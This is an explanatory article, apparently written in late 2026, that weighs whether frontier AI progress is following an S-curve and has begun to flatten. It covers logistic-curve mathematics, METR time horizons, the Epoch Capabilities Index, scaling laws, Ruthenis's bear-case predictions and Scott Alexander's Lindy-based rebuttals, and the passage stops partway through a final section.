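# Has AI Progress Begun to Flatten? The S-Curve Argument from Costly Compute, Disappointing Products and Shifting Forecasts

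## What an S-curve is and how AI progress is measured

An S-curve, or logistic curve, grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced it in 1838 as a model of population growth, and researchers now fit it to epidemics, the spread of new technologies and many other processes. Some observers of artificial intelligence believe that progress in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, follows such a curve and has already passed its steepest part. They argue that adding computing power, once cheap, has become expensive, that flagship models have disappointed, and that people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) within a few years now expect it later. Their opponents argue that growth has not slowed and, by some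 measures, has sped up.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "progress", which can refer to different quantities on different scales.

### The logistic curve

The formula of the curve is

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where h(t) is the level of the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the very start, t0 is the date of the inflection point and e is the constant 2.718. The inflection point is the moment when the curve stops steepening, and h is then exactly half of L. Differentiating the formula and dividing by h gives the proportional growth rate:

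k(1 − h/L)

The bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. While h is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. As h nears L, the bracket shrinks toward zero and so does growth.

Suppose the quantity doubles every 4 months at the start, so that k is about 0.17 a month. At any later moment, the doubling time implied by the current growth rate is 4 / (1 − h/L) months. It is about 4.4 months at 10% of the ceiling, 8 at the inflection point and 40 at 90% of the ceiling. These figures describe only the current speed of growth. A quantity at 90% of its ceiling will never actually double again, because it can grow by only another ninth. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 25 months, so growth can go from looking almost exponential to looking nearly finished in a little over two years.

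### Three meanings of a bend

People who say the curve has bent may mean that the growth rate is falling, that the inflection point has passed, or that progress has stopped. The chart's axis determines which of these a reader can see. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic one. Steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the slope of that line is the growth rate.

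| Claim | On a linear axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| The growth rate is falling | The curve may still steepen every month | The line still rises, less steeply than before |
| The inflection point has passed | Each month adds less than the month before | The slope is below half its early value, with no visible mark at the moment of passing |
| Progress has stopped | Flat | Flat |

In the four-month example, the growth rate falls by 44% between a tenth of the ceiling and the inflection point, while the amount added each month nearly triples, from 1.6% of the ceiling to 4.3%. One analyst using a linear chart could report an acceleration and another using a logarithmic chart could report a slowdown, and both would have read their charts correctly.

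A growth rate can fall without a ceiling. A quantity that gains the same amount every month has no upper limit, but its proportional growth rate keeps falling. A trend that permanently slows from doubling every four months to doubling every seven has bent, but it is still exponential. The useful sense of "bend" is therefore a lasting fall in the rate of progress, and anyone who claims one has to name the measure and the scale.

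### Why early data hardly constrain the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why fitting a logistic curve to the record so far tends not to give reliable values of L and t0. Early observations carry plenty of information about k but very little about the later damping, which has barely begun to act. In the four-month example, the doubling time is 4.04 months when a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling and 4.44 months when it is at 10%. Ordinary measurement error is much larger than this twelve-day difference, so it is hard to tell whether the ceiling is a hundred times the present level or only ten times.

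To test this, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at about 27% of the ceiling, and estimated the ceiling from those points. Over 500 repetitions the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when the procedure was given the correct k. These averages are close to the true value, but single trials were much further off, and the procedure excluded any ceiling above 2 from the outset. They also constructed curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect data from the first half contain no information about the ceiling.

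Fits to partial data tend to err in one direction, putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The review *Forecasting* (2020) also warns that fitting programs flatten the curve "as early and as low" as their constraints allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues' usual example is peak oil, where forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent global peak while production kept rising.

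METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, declines to fit a logistic trend to its data partly for this reason. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the early data would produce "wildly different asymptotes", and the data had shown no slowing. Optimists face the same problem, because exponential growth to date is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

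Independent knowledge of the ceiling, L, would help. An epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, so L has an upper bound before the first case. AI capability has no agreed equivalent, and a limit on one method may not limit the whole field. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine. Each generation reached its limits and a better one replaced it, until the last, which had no successor.

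### Why test scores always level off

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a score between 0 and 100%. Such a score has a ceiling by construction. The usual model of how it relates to ability is itself a logistic function, here with ability in place of time. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives it as

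expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α the slope, which governs how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Epoch AI puts the difficulty at 145.4 and the slope at 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should then score 25%, and one with 150 should score 72%. Extending the calculation gives about 4% at 130 and 95% at 160. Three equal ten-point rises in capability, from 130 to 160, therefore raise the score by 21, 47 and then 23 percentage points. The score would still flatten near the top if capability accelerated throughout, and it would do so sooner.

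Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how the knowledge test MMLU went through this whole cycle. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 reached 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%, and the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

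A plateau near the top of a benchmark, which researchers call saturation, is therefore an artefact of the test and is no evidence about the underlying ability. A plateau at 40% on a sound benchmark would be evidence, because the test would still have room to register improvement. To follow progress over many years, researchers need a scale without a maximum score, and most of the discussion uses two such scales.

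### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues built the first version of this measure from 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The easiest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

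Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where no usable attempt existed. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers counted each run as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted

probability of success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

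where σ is the standard logistic function, t is the human time for the task, and β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same fitted curve passes through 0.8. With natural logarithms it equals h · e^(−1.39/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and both doubled at about the same pace. That agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the method's limits, two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, and better results on long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. METR (2026) later estimated that other reasonable curves would cut recent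 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The S-curve in this procedure shows how a single model's success at a single date varies with the length of the task. To measure progress, METR then plots the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons followed a nearly straight line, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

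METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks, and it compares the human times to those of a new hire without knowledge of the project. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any two-hour job or work unattended for two hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

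The time horizon has no maximum, but the test suite has few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or longer, and it came to consider any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. As the suite saturates, the error bars widen, whereas MMLU scores levelled off. Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In November 2026, METR published a revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

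### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview* in mid-2026, and linking them through models that have been scored on more than one. Suppose models A and B score 90% and 60% on an old benchmark, and only A is tested on a new one, where it scores 40%. The new benchmark must be harder, and A's two scores show roughly how much harder, so B's score on it can be estimated too. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to all the results, estimating every C, D and α in the formula above at the same time. A model's C is its ECI score.

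The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts the original GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at about 162. The 28% difference between those two scores is meaningless because it depends on where the zero is set. Flattening in the ECI can therefore only mean fewer points gained per year.

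*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reported that capability had risen in a straight line over time. The method did not impose this result, because the estimation does not use release dates. Developers can train their models towards particular benchmarks, and the index inherits this weakness from the benchmarks it combines.

The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon can both rise in a straight line, but the two lines need not mean the same thing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 15 points a year amounts to a doubling every four months. But the ratio is not fixed. If each doubling came to require 10 points, the ECI line would stay straight while the horizon's doubling time rose to eight months, and only the time-horizon chart would show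 a bend.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each step is tenfold. A series of models that improved steadily would therefore move quickly through the easier range and then seem to slow down. This effect mostly does not show in METR's published figures, because METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The relation may not stay regular for tasks that take weeks or months.

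### Inputs and outputs

Both yardsticks measure outputs, meaning what models can do. They don't measure inputs, which are the compute used to train and run a model, the money that pays for it, and the data the model learns from. The relationship between inputs and outputs can change in either direction. Suppose capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year while efficiency growth rises from twofold to fourfold, the product still grows eightfold a year and progress in capability doesn't slow. But if compute keeps growing fourfold a year and each quadrupling yields a smaller improvement, progress slows even though the spending trend hasn't changed. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data and size, describe part of this relationship for training.

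Of the three signs of flattening, the rising cost of compute concerns an input to AI progress. A disappointing flagship model concerns outputs, although the disappointment depends as much on customers' expectations as on the model's ability. A revised AGI forecast is a judgement about the future of both inputs and outputs. Outputs can also lag behind inputs, since a company that stops buying chips this year can still release models next year that it trained on chips it already owns.

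## The case that progress has already begun to flatten

The bear case is the argument that AI progress has begun to flatten. It connects the inputs of AI development to its outputs in five steps:

1. The large gains of recent years came from inputs that developers could increase cheaply, mainly training compute and text.
2. Those inputs are now expensive or nearly used up.
3. Each further unit of them buys a smaller improvement.
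4. Capability will therefore improve more slowly.
5. Disappointing products and later AGI dates are the first signs of the slowdown.

Its supporters defend different parts of this argument, and some of them stop short of step 4.

### Costly inputs and smaller returns

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, set out the first step in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. According to his *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much on their predecessors because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI made each model larger and trained it on more text. After GPT-4, developers kept increasing model size and training effort but saw smaller improvements. From late 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport likens pretraining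 to building a car and post-training to tuning it. He expects post-training to produce somewhat better products, but not the large improvements seen in earlier generations.

Part of Newport's evidence comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the scaling approach for years. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies describe 2025's models as much more useful than 2024's, even though the newer ones scored better on benchmarks. This is one critic's impression, which is weak evidence about the whole industry.

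The second step has more authoritative support. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and it published its third report in November 2026. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the twelve panellists concluded that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. They added that AI "is not yet paying its way", which matters because developers need revenue or investors to fund the next increase in compute.

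Developers could in principle replace scarce human writing with synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. A Data Stewards commentary on Stanford's annual AI Index reports that mixing synthetic and real data can speed up pretraining, but the resulting models do no better than those trained on high-quality real data. It adds that training on synthetic data alone works only in narrower or smaller settings.

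However, the AI100 panel did not predict a general slowdown. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling is meeting its limits. The last is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel had reason to be careful. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, presented the report at Stanford in November. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), his talk would cover why the field's insiders had underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go.

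Scaling laws make the third step precise. In their usual form, error falls by a fixed proportion each time developers multiply compute by ten, leaving aside any error that compute can't remove. Suppose that proportion is 20%. An error of 100 then falls to 80, 64 and 51 as compute rises from 1 unit to 10, 100 and 1,000. The first improvement, of 20 points, takes 9 extra units of compute, while the third, of 13 points, takes 900.

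Returns of this kind were already shrinking when AI was improving fastest. Progress continued because developers kept multiplying their compute and improving their methods. Shrinking returns therefore do not imply a bend unless growth in compute and methods also slows, or returns are worse than the scaling law predicts.

A model can also improve its answer by working on it for longer, which takes more inference compute, the computation spent when a model is used. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that inference compute probably has diminishing returns too. The argument uses a model by Villalobos and Atkinson in which doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Performance then depends on the product of the two, so a tenfold increase in either helps by the same amount, and the returns shrink in the same way. The paper leaves open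 the possibility that inference compute is different in kind, in which case the conclusion would fail.

Sara Hooker, formerly head of Cohere Labs and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, questions the link between compute and performance more broadly. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her main examples. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found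 a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones.

Both examples compare a newer small model with an older large one. They show that better data and methods can more than make up for smaller size, but a large model built with the newer methods might be better still. Parameter counts also overstate the saving in compute, because developers now train small models for longer. Better methods can also keep capability rising after compute growth slows. Hooker's essay is therefore rather weak evidence that AI progress is flattening, though it is good evidence against buying ever more compute.

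### Slower progress and a dead end

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the discussion forum LessWrong, expects that no currently known method of improving large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) will produce AGI. He does not claim that pretraining will plateau, and he expects progress to continue. But he thinks it will increasingly consist of gains on particular tasks, with steeply diminishing returns in general intelligence.

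Ruthenis thinks that an LLM is competent on problems whose solutions appear in its training data and on close variants of them. This would explain why a model can do one task very well but fail at a similar one that anyone with the first skill could do. Long projects are harder because they require staying on course after the situation has become too complicated for any memorised pattern. More training gives the model more patterns and lets it get further before it goes off course, but he doubts that this will ever be enough. He guesses that the missing insights are 5 to 15 years away. He also expects that AGI would by default kill everyone within a year of its invention, so he considers a dead end in current methods good news.

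Whether progress is slowing is a separate question from whether current methods will reach AGI. Someone could believe that progress is slowing because nobody can soon afford a thousand times more compute, yet still think that this much compute would produce AGI. Ruthenis is close to the opposite view, that LLMs will get better at coding every month but never become general.

The two claims also need different evidence. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reports findings from the index that bear on each. AI models passed human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, which is evidence against a slowdown. Yet a top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. That gap fits the picture of a patchy intelligence that may never become general, but a single measurement of it doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

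### Predictions from March 2025

*A Bear Case* is unusually useful because Ruthenis committed himself to predictions, several of which can now be graded.

| Prediction | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4, and later versions will continue the pattern | Supported by GPT-5's reception, doubtful on measured capability |
| Models will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Right about the result, early if the hardest problems count |
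| Reasoning training will not carry over far beyond tasks with easily checked answers | Partly supported, still open |
| Agents will remain poor at long, complex work | Wrong on benchmarks, partly right in the workplace |
| LLMs will reduce demand for junior developers while serving mostly as tools | Consistent with the data so far |
| Rival views will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
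| Current methods will not produce AGI | Too early to grade |

GPT-5 disappointed many of its users, and Newport called it "just fine". The Epoch Capabilities Index is less favourable to the prediction. GPT-4.5 would have to score above 138, halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 to be larger than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months after GPT-5, scores about 12 points higher, which at the index's original ratio corresponds to more than two doublings of METR's time horizon. Ruthenis had predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" for these later versions, so higher scores alone cannot refute him. He had also pictured GPT-5.5 as a model trained on about a thousand times more compute, perhaps by 2029. OpenAI used the name in April 2026, so the version number alone does not test his view about compute.

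FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. Ruthenis did not define beating it, and he acknowledged that it might take years. After he wrote, Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

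Ruthenis wrote that he did not expect longer reasoning to lead to mathematics being "solved", and that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail. A saturated benchmark falls far short of solved mathematics, but the AI100 panel now counts mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming, so his caveat deserves more weight than it did in 2025.

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem step by step. The evidence on it somewhat supports his view but does not settle the question. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where answers are comparatively easy to check. The Decoder also cites productivity gains of 14 to 26% in customer support and software development, with weaker or even negative effects on work that needs more judgement. But these figures describe people working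 with AI tools, so they do not isolate what a model learned from reasoning training. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after that training on tasks without checkable answers.

Judged by benchmarks, the prediction about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, has proved least accurate. Ruthenis thought agents were about as bad at staying on course as in the days of GPT-3.5. Yet even the low end of METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than double the time horizon of GPT-5, released six months earlier. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder. Some of that rise may be due to memorisation, as Ruthenis suspected of benchmarks in general. An OpenAI audit of the test in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen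 some of the problems in training.

His other objection to benchmarks was that their tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply. It still grew, though, so Naam's data are clearer evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the level and speed of progress than that progress is flattening.

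Evidence from the labour market fits the bear case better. Ruthenis expected a senior developer with AI tools to do the work of a senior developer with a junior team. The Decoder reports that employment among US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers keeps growing. Businesses' use of AI agents remains in single digits in almost every department. Other causes, such as a general fall in hiring, could explain part of the drop among young developers, and low adoption may only mean that companies are slow to change.

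Ruthenis also expected the evidence to leave little room for views other than his by the end of 2025, but this did not happen. According to Naam, influential forecasts in late 2026 still predicted that within a year AI would complete tasks that take people years.

### Earlier announcements of a plateau

People have claimed before that AI progress was flattening. The essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, the consensus was disappointment. Critics objected that the model was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but improved benchmark scores only moderately. GPT-3 later became the basis of commercial products, and its successor, GPT-4, roughly doubled GPT-3's score on MMLU.

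A 2022 LessWrong post claimed that AI had made its "noob gains", gym slang for the rapid progress of new weightlifters. Its argument, which closely resembled today's bear case, was that training runs already cost millions of dollars, Moore's law was slowing, programming tools had matured, and the important research ideas were several years old. Marcus, who was making related arguments, warned in a newsletter post that the world might not have enough data or compute for scaling to succeed. He cited a draft estimate that mastering a single benchmark would take more than a quarter of US annual electricity consumption.

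In 2021, models solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. One of the dataset's creators published a forecast of about 50% for June 2025 and 80% for 2028 (McAleese, 2024). OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024. The problems had been public for three years by then, so memorisation may account for part of the score, but probably not for most of such a large gain.

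The reports of late 2024 were more accurate. Two years had passed since OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and no laboratory had produced a convincing leap beyond it. Willison (2024) described a new dominant narrative that model scaling was dead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the "age of scaling" had given way to a new age of discovery. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, quoted him but called it premature to declare scaling dead.

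Later events supported the reports on pretraining but contradicted the wider conclusion that many readers drew. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, reportedly fell short of the company's own expectations. But reasoning training drove the next round of gains, and o1, an early product of that method, had been available since September 2024, before most of the articles about pretraining hitting a wall appeared.

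These episodes are a reason for caution about the current claim that progress has flattened. In each case, observers correctly noticed that something had become expensive or had disappointed, then inferred too much about the whole field. But the sample is small, and false alarms would also precede the real slowdown in a technology that does follow an S-curve. Unlike in 2022, supporters of the claim can now argue that inference compute, the most recent substitute for pretraining, is subject to the same diminishing returns.

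### Whether the three signs confirm one another

Expensive compute, disappointing products and later AGI forecasts are all cited as evidence that progress is flattening, but they may not be independent. If GPT-4.5 disappointed because further pretraining had become expensive and produced little improvement, the first two are largely the same piece of evidence.

Disappointing products also change forecasts. In the discussion under *A Bear Case*, one participant gave a 20% chance that the abilities of LLMs would still lead to a rapid takeoff, and said this seemed less likely with "each new underwhelming advancement". Because the products led to the revised forecast, counting both as evidence of flattening would count the products twice.

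The strength of this evidence depends on whether the three signs are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 25% chance that progress is flattening and thinks each sign is twice as likely to appear if it is flattening as if it is not. Three independent signs would multiply the odds by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, and raise the probability to 73%. If the second and third signs follow from the first, the odds only double, to 2:3, and the probability is 40%. The true figure lies between the two, because a product can disappoint for reasons unrelated to compute, and forecasters look at more than products.

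The experts are also not fully independent of one another. Newport relies partly on Marcus. Hooker wrote her own essay and was one of the AI100 panel's twelve members, so the panel's conclusion is only partly independent of hers. Forecasts add most when the forecaster used information that the other signs don't contain, such as knowledge of chip supply or unreleased models.

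## The opposing views: no bend yet, or a bend still to come

People reject the bear case on two grounds. Some see no lasting slowdown in progress and no good reason to expect one at any particular date. Others expect a slowdown, but not until 2027 or around 2030. Neither group believes that AI can improve exponentially forever.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out the first view in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He grants that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves), since every growing process meets a physical or practical limit. But this doesn't establish when growth will slow. Anyone who uses it to argue that AI will never reach some dangerous level also needs a reason to think the limit lies below that level.

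### Levelling off forecast too early

Alexander collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten but it continued. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that the decline in countries with falling birth rates would soon slow. Instead, the rates kept falling at a steady pace, and each new projection diverged from them from about the year the UN made it. Birth rates may finally have flattened in South Korea in 2025, but they are still falling in Colombia and Chile.

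The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake with solar power. In successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook*, it expected yearly installations to level off near their latest value, but they kept growing. Alexander's remaining case is a curve that researchers at the Wharton business school fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026.

These cases show that well-informed forecasters can predict a levelling-off too early, year after year. But Alexander chose them because they were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. He says the forecasters had no particular limit in mind and just felt that the trend had gone far enough. The bear case deserves more credit than their forecasts because it names limits on compute and text.

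### The Lindy estimate

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For AI this is only partly possible. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data or why scaling laws hold. For a process that nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the expectation that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

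He illustrates the idea with a geyser. Suppose a traveller arrives at a random moment between two eruptions. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let a be the time since the last eruption. The geyser will stay quiet for at least a further time s only if the whole interval is longer than a + s, which means that the share already passed is below a/(a + s). So

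probability of lasting at least s longer = a / (a + s)

If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, it has a 10/70 chance of staying quiet for another hour, and therefore an 86% chance of erupting. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in a billion.

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is about 22%. It has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years.

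Alexander describes the seven years as both an average and a median. Under this formula, seven years is the median, while the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the mean to be seven years, the formula within the same family of distributions becomes (a/(a + s))², which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. He admits that he doesn't know what this kind of distribution would mean for AI.

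### Start dates and known limits

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary start date for the trend, and the same formula gives quite different estimates for other defensible dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% |
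| 2019, the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |

By Alexander's own rule, the count should start when the trend last changed shape. Both METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024, so the last row is the one that fits the current pace. It gives even odds of a change within two years, but that change could be a slowdown or another speed-up like the one in 2024.

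The formula also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given period as it ages. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, explains this through the hazard, the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. For the distribution behind Lindy's Law, the hazard at age t is c/t, where c is a constant, so it falls over time. By contrast, an atom's hazard of decay is constant, and a person's hazard of death rises with age. A trend that uses up a limited stock of text or money seems more like a person in this respect.

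This objection is weaker than it looks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the effect also appears when the hazard is constant or rising, as long as observers are unsure how high it is. Suppose half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance. A new trend has a 42% chance of ending within two years. One that has lasted seven years almost certainly belongs to the 5% group, so its chance of ending in the next two years is only about 10%, even though the yearly chance in each group hasn't changed.

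Cook, in *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, calls Lindy estimates crude because they use only survival time. This weakens the estimate for AI, because a good deal is known about AI's inputs. Alexander himself prefers forecasts that use this knowledge, and he notes that people who model AI progress in detail expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. He offers the Lindy estimate to readers who distrust those models, and it still gives a 22% chance of a break by mid-2028.

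He challenges sceptics to produce their own model, with figures for data-centre growth and improvements in algorithms, or else accept the default. Supporters of the bear case have met this challenge only in part. They have identified the inputs that are running short, but have not calculated how much the shortage should slow progress.

### Successive S-curves

A field can keep growing after each of its methods flattens, if a new method takes over in time. Alexander's example is airspeed, where turbojets replaced propellers, and ramjets replaced turbojets, as each older engine reached its limit.

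How fast the whole field grows depends on how much each new method raises the ceiling and how soon it arrives. If every method raises the ceiling tenfold and a new one takes over every three years, the record doubles every 11 months on average. If new methods arrive every six years instead, the record doubles every 22 months, and the growth curve bends even though each method still raises the ceiling tenfold. The curve also bends if each method raises the ceiling by a fixed amount rather than a fixed multiple.

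The airspeed example supports both sides, because the record did stop rising. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

AI has had at least one handover of this kind, when reasoning training produced new gains as those from pretraining were shrinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several measures of capability sped up at about that time. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

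In a sequel, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Lindy's Law gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important invention, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of arrival within about five. He considers these waits upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI systems may soon add to it. He also expects developers to exploit a new method quickly, because they already have the compute. They spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up.

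In the same essay he predicts that if scaling hits a wall, laboratories will spend "a few months of confusion" trying ideas they already have before scaling resumes where it stopped. That is hard to reconcile with a median wait of nine years. Nobody knows how large the next idea has to be. A few months is plausible if it is about as large as reasoning training, which was already available when pretraining slowed, but the same Lindy estimate allows for a much longer pause if AI needs another invention on the scale of the transformer.

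There may also be no suitable successor. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five things that could hold AI back: compute, algorithms, data, the pace of scientific discovery and the unpredictability of the world. A limit on any one would be enough to end exponential growth. The post particularly emphasizes experiments, since AI can generate hypotheses quickly but testing them takes time.

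One commenter replied that people learn from far less data than language models need, so more efficient methods must exist. The author answered that evolution may have built much of this learning into the brain, which would weaken the comparison. The commenter also agreed that AI progress will probably follow an S-curve, but expected it to level off far above human ability. If so, the S-curve argument would be right about the shape of the curve but would not reassure people worried about very capable AI.

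### A slowdown that lies ahead

The second opposing view is that much of the bear case's reasoning is right but its timing is wrong. On this view, present methods still produce large gains because developers are increasing their inputs very quickly, and progress will slow when they can no longer do so.

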